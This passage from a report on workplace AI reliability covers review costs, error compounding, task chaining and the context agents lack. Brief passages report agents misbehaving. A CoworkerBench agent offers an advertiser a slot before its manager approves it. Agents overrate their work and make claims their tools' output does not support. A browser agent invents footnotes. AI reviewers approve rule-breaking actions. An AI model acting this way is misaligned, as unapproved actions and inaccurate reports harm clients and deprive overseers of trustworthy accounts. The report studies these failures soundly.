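### Knowing which results are wrong

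An unreliable agent would be much easier to use if its failures were predictable. Suppose the accountant knew that her AI always succeeded with service companies and always failed with manufacturers, and that 60% of her clients were service companies. She could skip the 8-minute review and repair only the manufacturers' statements. Her expected time would fall from 22 minutes to 14, and no errors would reach her clients. If the AI failed just as often but at random, its acceptance rate would be the same, but she would have to review every statement.

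Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents can identify their own failures. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on two tests, one made up of general research questions and the other of customer-service requests such as refunds and changed bookings. After each task, the model rated its confidence in its own work.

The models have become better calibrated, which means their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But to know which results to check, the accountant also needs the models to give successes higher confidence than failures. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every result and succeeds 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help her choose which ones to check. Newer models have generally become better at separating successes from failures in customer service. On the research questions they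 have barely improved, and some of the latest have become worse.

Many models also still performed differently when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Overall, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over the two years. They used only two tests, with a single harness for each, and the newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. More recent models may be more reliable.

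### What if the reviewer misses errors?

The calculations for the accountant have assumed so far that her review catches every error. If it catches only a share d of them, the rest reach the client and cost C minutes each:

expected time = M + R + (1 − p) × [d × F + (1 − d) × C]

The table again uses 2 minutes for the model, 8 for the review, 30 for a repair and 600 for an uncaught error. The middle column assumes that 60% of the AI's results are acceptable.

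| Errors the review catches | Expected time with review | Success rate above which skipping the review pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22 minutes | 98.6% |
| 90% | 45 minutes | 98.4% |
| 75% | 79 minutes | 98.1% |
| 50% | 136 minutes | 97.2% |
| One-third | 174 minutes | 95.8% |

If the accountant misses one error in ten, the expected time doubles and the task no longer counts as exposed. If she catches fewer than about 83% of the errors, she would be better off doing the work by hand.

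The values in the right-hand column fall because a review that misses errors is less useful, so skipping it becomes worthwhile even with a less reliable AI. The lower values are not a reason to trust the AI more. With a 60% success rate and no review, her expected time would be 242 minutes.

These figures are pessimistic in some ways. They are based on the assumptions that every failure is a 600-minute error and that the accountant makes no mistakes when she works alone. If she made a 600-minute error in one set of statements out of twenty, working by hand would take her an average of 90 minutes, including the time lost to errors, and the AI would save time as long as she caught about 70% of its errors.

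The accountant could also catch more errors by reviewing for longer. Lijo assumes that a reviewer's chance of having found an error rises quickly at first and then levels off. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the chance of detection also depends on effort. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, Lijo's formula implies that her 8-minute review would catch about 80% of errors, and her expected time would be 68 minutes. Reviewing for 19 minutes would catch about 98% and cut her expected time to 38 minutes. The AI would then save her time, but not enough for the task to count as exposed.

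Lijo's model also implies that as an AI improves, a worker who knows its error rate should spend less time checking, so the work gets faster but just as many errors get through. Quality improves only when the AI becomes so reliable that checking is no longer worth the time. This result depends on the assumed shape of the detection curve, and nobody has yet confirmed it in people.

### How well do people catch AI errors?

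*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

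The effect seems much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of experts assessing tissue samples. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the rate among those with wrong advice must be higher. Correct advice led the experts to fix 29 mistakes, so the AI's advice did almost as much good as harm.

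The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants. People were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

Programmers admit to similar habits. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 software developers, and only a quarter said they read every line of AI-written code before running it. Almost all (99.1%) had at some point accepted code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. One such bug in a thousand programs would be enough to count, so this figure doesn't measure how often it happens. Developers who read the code more carefully reported such bugs less often.

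Experts also miss many errors when AI isn't involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which researchers gave peer reviewers scientific papers containing deliberate mistakes. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses helped only a little. If the accountant caught errors at that rate, AI would nearly triple the time she spends on the task. She would probably do better, because figures in a ledger are easier to verify than a paper's argument, but none of these studies tested accountants.

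AI could do some of the reviewing, though it has similar weaknesses. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs another AI had written from company filings. In a test where errors were common, the reviewer let no wrong figures through when told the true error rate. When told errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let an error through in 22.5% of the briefs.

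Barres and colleagues found that AI reviewers can also overlook the same mistakes as the agents they check. They asked five models whether an agent had handled its workday well, without giving them the list of requirements. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed days. In many cases, the reviewer described the action that broke a requirement and approved of it.

### When review comes too late

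These formulas all assume that a person reviews the result before anyone uses it. An agent that sends messages or makes bookings as it works can do damage before the review begins.

One CoworkerBench task puts the agent in charge of a television schedule after a network broadcast has displaced a local programme. GPT-6.2 Astra rebuilt the schedule correctly and told its colleagues. But on two of the three simulated days, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. On one of those days, it then tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had already received it.

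A manager could avoid this by approving every message, but reviewing them would take up part of the day. Agents in the test met 92.8% of technical requirements but only 61.3% of those involving discretion and fairness. Professionals who did the same simulated workdays were no better at discretion, although they were new to the company and worked against a clock running eight times faster than normal. Giving the job to a person therefore wouldn't necessarily prevent such mistakes.

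### Tasks that tolerate errors or are cheap to check

Someone might object that 98.6% is far too strict for most work. The figure depends heavily on the cost of an uncaught error, and the accountant's example uses an expensive one. With the same 8-minute review and 30-minute repair, the required success rate changes as follows:

| Cost of an uncaught error | Success rate needed to skip the review |
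|---|---|
| 38 minutes or less | None: reviewing never pays |
| 60 minutes | 73.3% |
| 600 minutes | 98.6% |
| 6,000 minutes | 99.87% |

A first draft of an internal memo may belong in the top row, because a colleague will notice any mistake and fix it in a few minutes. Statements that a bank will use to decide on a loan may belong in the bottom row. Current agents are reliable enough to do some tasks like the memo unsupervised.

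Other tasks are easy to check even though mistakes would be serious. If the accountant's software could verify a result in one minute instead of eight, an AI that failed nine times out of ten would still halve her time, assuming the software caught every error and repairs still took 30 minutes. Programmers can often test code by running it, which may be one reason they adopted AI so early. But if a proper review took the accountant 30 minutes, even an AI that never failed couldn't halve her time if she kept reviewing its work.

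The objection is right that no single success rate suits all work. But it is less reassuring for tasks where mistakes are serious and the output is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. They are then most likely to miss errors in the work that most needs careful review.

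The accountant's task includes both kinds of work. She can confirm in seconds that the totals add up, but checking that the company recorded a sale in the right quarter may mean reading the contract. If she has to do that for every sale, reviewing the AI's work could take almost as long as doing it herself.

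## What is lost when a job is split into tasks?

Splitting a job into tasks leaves out how the tasks depend on one another. An exposure index adds up the task scores, so if an accountant's quarterly report consists of ten tasks of equal length and AI could speed up nine of them, the index scores the work at 0.9. But a client will accept an agent's report only if every essential part is good enough. One wrong part can make the whole report useless and reduce its score to 0.

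Both calculations can be right. If the accountant does the tenth task herself, it makes sense to add up the time saved on the other nine, because she keeps it. If the agent has to deliver the report alone, the nine good parts don't make up for the bad one. The choice of scoring can matter a lot even for the same work. GPT-6 Astra's scores on Agents' Last Exam with and without partial credit differ by 25 points.

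### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability p, and its errors are independent, which means that a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at another more or less likely. If the job has n steps, the chance that all of them are right is:

chance of complete success = pⁿ

An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step gets all the steps right in a ten-step job about 60% of the time, and in a twenty-step job about 36% of the time. To complete all twenty steps 90% of the time, it would have to be right about 99.5% of the time at each step.

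In real work, errors tend to cluster. Suppose most of the accountant's clients keep tidy records and a few keep chaotic ones. The agent gets 99.5% of the steps right for nine clients in ten, and only 54.5% for the tenth. Its average is still 95%, but it now gets all ten steps right for 86% of clients, because most of its errors fall on the same few reports.

Agents can also notice and fix their own mistakes. If an agent corrects half of its errors before they do damage, its effective accuracy at each step is 97.5%. The table shows the effect of these changes.

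| Agent that is right 95% of the time at each step | All of ten steps right | All of twenty steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no corrections | 60% | 36% |
| Independent errors, agent corrects half | 78% | 60% |
| Independent errors, agent corrects four-fifths | 90% | 82% |
| Errors mostly on one client in ten, no corrections | 86% | 81% |

There is good evidence that failures in software work cluster on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

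There is less evidence on self-correction. The Center for AI Safety found that agents working on freelance projects tended to overrate their own output, so it added the separate critic. The agent kept revising until the critic accepted the work or the budget ran out. This improved the results, but the Center doesn't say by how much, and a critic can only help with faults it can detect.

### Does success fall as tasks get longer?

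If compounding caused most failures, agents should fail more often on longer tasks, which usually involve more steps. METR's tests show this pattern clearly. They include about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and skilled professionals have done many of them under timed conditions. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

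Here t is the time the task takes a person, β describes how steeply success falls as t rises, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. In March, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over an hour.

METR also counts a task as long only if its parts are connected. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is therefore a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Several hours spent debugging a complex system can count as one long task, because each fix reveals new problems that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand.

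METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the test to much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

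The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Mertens and colleagues found a much weaker link between task length and failure in the written O*NET tasks they tested. Their slope, the change in the log-odds of success when a task gets ten times as long, was −0.27, compared with −1.08 in METR's data. The table shows what each slope means for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on tasks of a given length.

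| | Slope | Success on tasks ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Written O*NET tasks | −0.27 | 53% |
| METR's software tasks | −1.08 | 34% |
| Ten times as many steps with independent errors | | 0.6% |

Even METR's slope is far too shallow to be explained by errors simply compounding over longer tasks, and the same is true for a single model. If Claude Opus 4.6 ran a constant risk of a fatal error per hour of work, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of almost four hours. METR's estimate is a little over one hour, and the other reasonable curves it tried give at most twice that. Differences between tasks of the same length must therefore matter a great deal, as GPT-5's results also suggest.

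The slope affects how workers would experience progress in AI. If it is steep, AI can quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. If it is flat, success rises gradually at every length, like a tide, as it did in the MIT study.

### Why do the two slopes differ?

Mertens and colleagues examined several explanations. METR's data include tasks that take only seconds, which agents almost always get right, but leaving out the shortest tasks only changes the slope to −0.99. Fithian's (2026) reanalysis of METR's data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also suggests that short tasks aren't the reason, since tasks hardly got harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes but got steadily harder beyond that. Most of the O*NET tasks take between one and ten hours, a range where METR's slope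 is steep.

Errors in the task times could also flatten the slope, because the MIT graders estimated the times and nobody measured them. Mertens and colleagues calculated that these errors would explain the whole difference only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5. That seems unlikely, because METR found that about 80% of its own estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. Smaller errors could still explain part of the difference.

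When the researchers fitted a separate curve for each of the 41 models, most were about as flat as the combined curve, so combining the results did not hide steeper slopes for most of them.

They think the kind of work matters more. METR's tasks tend to have definite answers, such as finding a subtle bug, while there may be many acceptable ways to write a training plan. But the subject alone can't be the reason, because the slope for computing occupations in the MIT study was only −0.29. The form of the result may matter more, since one serious bug can make a program fail its test, while a manager might accept a written plan with a weak paragraph.

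The 700-word limit may also have made the slope flatter, because a week-long task and an hour-long one both ended in a page or two of text, with a similar number of places to go wrong. Mertens and colleagues argue instead that the limit would have made the slope steeper, by hurting answers to longer tasks most.

The slope relating task length to acceptance also varied between job families. For business and financial work it was −0.18, so a tenfold increase in task length would lower the acceptance rate from about 56% to 51%. In half of the 22 families, including law, the researchers found no clear relationship.

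In one proposed model, an agent succeeds if it completes all of a task's critical steps before making its first fatal error. A flat slope between task length and success could then mean that longer tasks contain few extra critical steps, or that other differences between tasks hide the effect of length. The slope alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The Remote Labor Index is even harder to reconcile with simple compounding, because agents did no worse on its longer projects and perhaps slightly better. The best agent completed only about 38 projects, so the slight rise may be due to chance. But there is no sign of a steep fall. If success fell with length about as steeply as METR found, an agent that completed 15.8% of projects of one length would complete only about 6% of those ten times as long. The Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons describe this mix of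 work poorly.

Compounding therefore explains only part of the gap between ratings and tests. It fits work with many linked steps and a definite result, such as software or accounts that have to balance. It may also explain some of the freelance project failures caused by missing parts or corrupted files. But the most common fault Mazeika and colleagues found was poor quality, and an agent that draws at a child's level would fail even a project that required only one drawing.

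Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports another example from METR's November tests, in which models had to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Those failures seem to reflect poor judgment more than an accumulation of small mistakes.

### When one weak task limits the rest

Economists use the term "O-ring production" for work in which every part has to be good. Michael Kremer named it in 1993 after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to jobs. In its model, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do.

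An invented example shows how this works. An accountant has eight hours to prepare a client's accounts and advise the client on them. The quality of each task depends on the time she gives it, from 0 for no time to 1 for all eight hours. If she splits her day equally, the value of her work is:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Now software prepares the accounts with a quality of 0.5, no better than hers, and she spends the whole day on the advice:

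0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The value of the work doubles. Software with a quality of 0.3 would still be worth using, even though it prepares accounts much worse than she does. But if the software ruined the accounts completely, the work would have no value, however good her advice was.

An exposure index would record only that AI can do half of her job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other's quality, indices that add them up this way overstate how many workers AI will displace. Automation can even raise workers' pay, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. Their conclusion wouldn't hold for a job whose parts customers could buy and use separately.

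How automation affects employment depends partly on customer demand. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers lawyers who have automated 90% of their work. If better and cheaper service attracts enough new clients, the remaining 10% could fill their day. If it doesn't, there will be less work and fewer lawyers. Two occupations with the same average exposure can also fare differently, depending on whether the exposed tasks are minor or are bottlenecks that determine the quality of the service.

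Tasks can also be linked through learning. *Workflows and Automation* models jobs in which doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or no output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. An accountant might keep reconciling a ledger by hand because doing so helps her understand the client's business. Automating the remaining tasks adds more output, because workers no longer need the practice.

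### When handing over more steps saves time

Links between tasks can also make AI more useful than separate ratings suggest. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a firm can give AI several consecutive steps and have a worker check only the final result. The researchers call this a chain. Its chance of success falls with every added step, just as in the compounding formula, but the worker has one check to do instead of several. If the result is wrong, the AI tries the whole chain again. The expected time is:

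expected time = (time to prompt and check the last step) / (chance that every step succeeds)

The table uses the numbers from one of their examples, treated here as minutes.

| | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |
| All three as a chain | 39 | 4 | 26% | 15.6 |

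None of these steps would count as exposed by itself under the 2023 rubric, because AI makes the first two slower and saves only 44% of the time on the third, which is below the 50% threshold. An index that added the three ratings would be 0, yet the chain saves 60% of the time the work takes by hand. Without a chain, the firm's best option would be to use AI for the third step alone, and the three steps would take 35.4 minutes in total.

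The firm does better with the chain even though the AI fails about three times out of four, because each failure takes up only four minutes. This is true only if the final check is quick and reveals any earlier mistake. If the check took more than about nine minutes, the firm would do better without the chain. An accountant who has to read contracts to check the sales could easily need longer. This calculation, like GDPval's for repeated tries, assumes that every try has the same chance of success.

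The order of the steps also affects how much time AI saves. In another of the researchers' examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, using AI saves no time, so the firm does everything by hand in 28 minutes. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI can do them as a chain, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. An exposure index would give both jobs the same score.

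Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in records of Claude usage. O*NET doesn't list an occupation's tasks in the order people do them, so they had GPT-5-mini put them in a plausible order. They also used a catalogue of business processes in which practitioners had recorded the order of the steps. In both datasets, the steps people used AI for were next to each other more often than would be expected by chance. Among similar O*NET tasks, people were about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the one immediately before or after.

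The evidence on whole jobs is mixed. In the business processes, people used AI for fewer steps when the exposed steps were scattered. In the O*NET occupations, the researchers found no clear effect, possibly because a language model supplied the task order. None of these results shows that using AI for one step causes people to use it for another. People may use AI for neighbouring tasks simply because those tasks are alike.

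### The work between the tasks

Someone also has to connect the tasks. If the accountant finds an odd payment, she may have to ask the sales manager about it, decide whether to delay the report while she waits, and warn the colleague who is preparing the tax return. O*NET lists some kinds of coordination, such as supervising staff, as tasks, but a list of separate tasks can easily miss these smaller exchanges.

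Hand-offs between workers can take up a lot of time. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three tasks, in which anyone who passes work to another person must spend extra time doing so. The firm needs at least 9 units of labour without hand-offs and 18 with them, even after it combines two of the tasks into one job to avoid the most time-consuming hand-off. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how coordination could account for half the labour in a job without appearing in any task score.

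Agent tests also leave out much of this work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that require working in a team, such as project management. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and notes that most jobs involve dealing with other people. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on either test without showing that it can keep the accountant's colleagues informed.

Leaving out coordination could make a rating too high or too low. If AI takes over one step in the middle of the accountant's work, she may have to explain the task to it, collect the result and pass it on, none of which she had to do before. If it takes over several steps that three people used to share, the firm no longer needs the hand-offs between those people.

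Firms may also change who does what. Gans describes a radiologist whose hospital starts using AI to read scans. The hospital could have one person both consult with other doctors, as she does now, and monitor the AI, or it could give each job to a specialist. Ratings based on today's list of radiologists' tasks can't show which option the hospital will choose.

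## What information does a task description leave out?

O*NET's one-line task descriptions omit most of what a worker needs to know, and would still do so if they listed every hand-off between workers. A rater who reads "verify accuracy of financial information" has to imagine a typical company, while the accountant doing the task knows the company, what went wrong last year, how her manager likes problems written up and where the files are.

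An AI doing her work could lack facts that a prompt could supply, access to software and data, or standards that nobody has written down. The table gives an invented example of each.

| What is missing | In the accountant's review | How an AI could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The client changed how it values its stock in April, and the firm ignores differences below $500 | Someone writes them in the prompt |
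| Access | The ledger is in the client's accounting software, and the bank records are behind a login | Someone gives it a connection and permission |
| Unwritten standards | How odd a payment has to look before it justifies a call to the client | It learns from examples and corrections, as a junior accountant would |

An unwritten standard can become a documented fact. The $500 limit may have been a habit for years before a manager put it in the firm's handbook.

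Exposure ratings explicitly account only for missing access, through the E2 label and the integration weight. The 2023 rubric has no label for tasks that depend on facts or standards the AI doesn't have. That omission is reasonable for a measure of assisted work, because the accountant can supply both herself, though this takes time.

In the earlier example, AI cut her expected time for a review from 60 minutes to 22. If she also has to spend 15 minutes explaining the client to the AI, the total rises to 37 minutes. She saves only 38% of her time, so the task no longer counts as exposed. If she can reuse the explanation for four quarterly reviews, they take about 26 minutes each on average, and the task counts as exposed again.

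### Tests with and without the facts

Most tests, including the Remote Labor Index and the MIT study, supply the facts needed for the task. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that gathering this information at work may be difficult, expensive or restricted by regulation. Their acceptance rates therefore show how models perform when given this information. Missing facts probably explain little of the low scores on tests like these, but they are a reason to expect worse results in a real office.

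GPT-5 did worse on GDPval, as graded by human experts, when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts by more than half. The shorter prompts left out where to find the data, how to approach the problem, and details of the format. The model's main difficulty was working out this missing context.

The experiment combined two problems. GPT-5 could have found the data by searching the files, as an employee would, but it could not have discovered an unstated preference about format. The researchers also tested only GPT-5 on the short prompts, so nobody knows how well an expert new to the job would have done.

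Graders rated 89% of GDPval's full prompts as well specified, meaning about as clear as instructions at work, and 8% as too vague. But a written request at work usually goes to someone who already knows the employer, so an AI given the same request has less information to work with.

Company-specific rules can matter even more. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 professional tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, with and without a short document of house rules. One task was to calculate a product's cost from its parts. The house rules for it were to add 12% for overheads at every level of assembly, to treat a missing price as zero and to enter −1 if a parts list referred back to itself.

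Claude passed 51 of 75 runs (68%) with the document and none without it. The zero is mostly a result of the study's design, because Tian and colleagues had invented many of the rules and a sensible answer based on different rules counted as wrong. The result doesn't show how often real work depends on such rules.

The agents were also told to use common conventions if they couldn't find the house rules, so they submitted an answer either way. A manager who gave the same instruction could get a neat cost report with the wrong overhead rate and no sign that anything was missing.

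Gains are smaller on tasks that don't depend on secret rules. Tian and colleagues cite other research in which similar documents raised success rates by 18 to 36 percentage points. They also cite a telecoms customer service test in which a procedures manual raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 34.2% to 51.8% and o4-mini's from 42.1% to 59.4%. Both models are old, but these figures are probably a better guide to what an ordinary company manual adds.

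Even with the house rules, Claude succeeded every time on only eight of the 15 tasks, and it never succeeded on three, including an inventory calculation. A second model, Qwen3.6-Plus, passed 17 of 75 runs with the document. On two of the tasks, it failed all ten runs as an agent. When the researchers instead pasted the rules and the data into a chat, it stated every rule correctly and got the right answer in all 20 conversations. The agent's failures therefore probably came from practical steps such as finding the files or saving the result in the right format.

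### Do agents ask for what they need?

Somerstep and colleagues removed key facts from about 3,200 of their simulated office scenarios to test whether an agent would ask for the missing information, as an employee could.

In one task, a manager wants to fill a "senior opening". The agent has to find everyone who has shown interest, schedule interviews "soon", contact the candidates and draft the hiring paperwork. The manager doesn't mention the job title, the time of the interviews or who is in charge of hiring, but a simulated user knows these facts and can answer the agent's questions.

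Most often, the agent asked for some of the missing facts but not all. It frequently finished the work anyway, and Somerstep and colleagues suggest that it could infer enough to do so. In some cases it may have guessed. For example, the hiring request doesn't include the interview time, so an agent that didn't ask would have had to make one up.

The researchers compared these results with the original scenarios, in which the agent had all the facts and worked alone. With a simulated user's help, the agent completed more of the workflow, but it got fewer tool calls right and made more claims that the tools' output didn't support. One likely reason is that the user saw only the agent's messages, not its tool calls. The user could notice that the agent hadn't mentioned sending an email, but not that it had entered the wrong date.

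The comparison has two weaknesses. When the agent was given a user to talk to, it was also given fewer facts, so the missing facts, rather than the conversation, may have caused the extra errors. The AI judge also scored the workflow by how fully the agent followed the right steps when it worked alone, but by how little steering it needed when it had a user. The fall in tool-call accuracy is more reliable than the rise in completion, because accuracy was measured the same way in both settings.

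### Access to software and data

An agent that knows the relevant facts still can't do a bookkeeping task if it can't open the ledger. Somerstep and colleagues estimated how much workplace software has a tool server that AI models can connect to. They used an AI model to match each of O*NET's 137 categories of workplace software, such as accounting software, to server descriptions in a public directory.

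Thirteen categories of workplace software (9.5%) matched a server an agent could connect to when the matching used only the category's definition. Adding product names such as QuickBooks raised this to 49 categories (35.8%), though the paper's text gives a limit of 33%. By either figure, agents had no ready-made connection to most kinds of workplace software.

The true coverage could be lower, because a server whose description resembles accounting software may not be able to do what an accountant needs. It could also be higher, because the directory doesn't include connections that companies have built privately.

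Agents also depend less on such connections than they used to, because they can operate ordinary programs through the screen. An agent that can click through accounting software as a person does, for example, may not need a special connection to it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes.

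An AI agent would need a login to do an accountant's work. The accountant's client may refuse to let an outside company's AI read its bank records, and a more capable model wouldn't change that.

### One researcher's attempt to hand over his job

Problems with skill, access and unwritten standards came up when Anson Ho tried to automate his own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes three tasks he gave to AI agents early that year, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. He chose tasks that were important to his work and likely to be hard for AI.

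The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for one of Epoch's economic models, which has more than 40 adjustable settings. Ho gave Claude Code the research paper, the original website and its documentation, a description of each graph, and the range of each setting. Claude quickly built a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's, and some features were missing. Claude had most of the information it needed, so it failed mainly for lack of skill. Ho estimated that a person who knew the paper would need several days to do the task.

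He then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article that he had already written himself, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. He supplied the survey questions and results, and links to earlier articles as examples of Epoch's style. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the questions and offered explanations without evidence.

Ho sent back about 40 comments over two rounds. Claude added graphs and links but introduced new problems, and the article still had so many small faults that he would rather have started again. He thought Claude's main difficulties were analysing data, making graphs and knowing too little about his preferences, more than writing good prose.

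The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and the newsletter platform Substack, which is tedious and usually takes Ho about two hours. Two agents had access to the software but couldn't use it reliably. Claude's browser extension struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes. At one point, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

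Ho gave the agents so much background that missing facts explain few of these failures. Unwritten preferences mattered mainly for the article. One person's attempts at three tasks can't show how common each problem is, but they show that an agent can fail even when it has the files and software.

Ho gave AI a 10% chance of managing the website by the end of 2026, 5% for the article and 10% for the publishing. Epoch's later tests don't repeat his exact tasks, so they can't show whether these forecasts are right. They include drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). No model met Epoch's standard in Hong's November test, although Fable 5.1 can now usually make a basic chart, which Claude struggled to do in Ho's article.

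### Standards that nobody has written down

Many of Ho's 40 comments probably described preferences he wouldn't have thought to list in advance. People often notice a preference only when they see work that violates it, so even someone willing to spend the time would struggle to put a complete set of standards in a prompt.

Examples don't always solve the problem either. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style when it made the cluttered chart in the October test, though a lack of design skill could also explain that failure. Written rules can fall short too, as the Remote Labor Index's testers found with their checklists.

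In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's shared judgement can be put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts along with real decisions about them, such as whether a software project accepted a piece of code or a conference accepted a paper. They compared how well different methods predicted those decisions.

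One method used only checks that software can perform automatically, such as whether code passes its tests. Another added written criteria for a language model to apply, such as whether a paper makes the right comparisons. The researchers also trained a model directly on the texts and the decisions. If the trained model predicts the decisions better than the written criteria do, it uses information the criteria leave out.

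Written criteria could express at least 85% of the shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. The unexplained part tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement. Spangher and colleagues allowed for useful criteria that their search might have missed, but they don't claim to have proved that the unexplained part is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily explain.

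Accounting wasn't one of the fields, but the result for law suggests that a written guide could cover most of what makes a good memo. However, the study measures what a whole community agrees on and treats one person's tastes as noise. The accountant's AI would still need to be told if her manager hates memos longer than a page, but a preference like that is easy to write down once somebody notices it.

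Writing more rules can also weaken an AI's judgement. When Spangher and colleagues made their models emphasize written criteria more, the models lost some of the judgement that the criteria didn't capture. An AI that follows a memo checklist too closely might cover all ten items but obscure the one problem the client needs to know about.

### Can memory and connectors solve the problem?

One view is that missing context is mostly an engineering problem. Companies already have much of the information in manuals, emails and old files, and they need to get the right parts to the agent. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) notes that companies' records of their procedures contain knowledge that a general model is unlikely to have learned in training.

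*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) proposes a way to give agents this information. Before starting work, the agent sends a request describing the process, its role and the state of the case. The system returns a small set of relevant rules, so the agent doesn't have to read whole manuals. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach for programming, in which agents build on stored notes and earlier fixes instead of rediscovering them. With a memory like this, the accountant would need to explain the client's April change only once.

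An agent can need surprisingly little information. Tian and colleagues cut the house rules document for one task from about 4,400 characters to 1,100, and Claude still succeeded every time. A company may find it harder to identify the information an agent needs than to store what it knows.

Those characters also have to be correct. Claude passed all five runs of the product-cost task with the correct rules, but failed all five when the researchers changed three rules to plausible but wrong values. An outdated rule in a company's memory could cause the same error every quarter, and a reviewer who relied on that memory would miss it.

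Some researchers are trying to extract unwritten standards, though others expect these to remain hard to pass on because no database contains them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer experts' unstated knowledge from their past decisions and express it in a form that helps novices. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), by a Shanghai company and Tongji University, describes a system that turns interviews and work records into rules, examples of mistakes and unusual cases for agents to use. Its developers report better answers to 177 professional questions, but they tested their own product, and answering a question is easier than finishing a job.

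The engineering view is convincing for facts and the technical side of access. Supplying a document produces large gains, and agents are getting better at using ordinary software. The view is weaker for permission, which depends on clients and regulators, and for judgement in unfamiliar cases. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria miss the most when work is new or surprising. An AI could learn from past decisions how the accountant handles late invoices, but those decisions would help less with the first payment to a company nobody at the firm has heard of.

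A new employee would struggle with that payment too. In CoworkerBench's simulated offices, professionals who were new to the company were no better than agents at discretion. People usually improve as they get to know an employer, and an agent with a good memory might too. GDPval and the experiments by Tian and Somerstep can't test this, because the agent starts each task with no experience of the company.

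## How much of the gap comes from the tests themselves?

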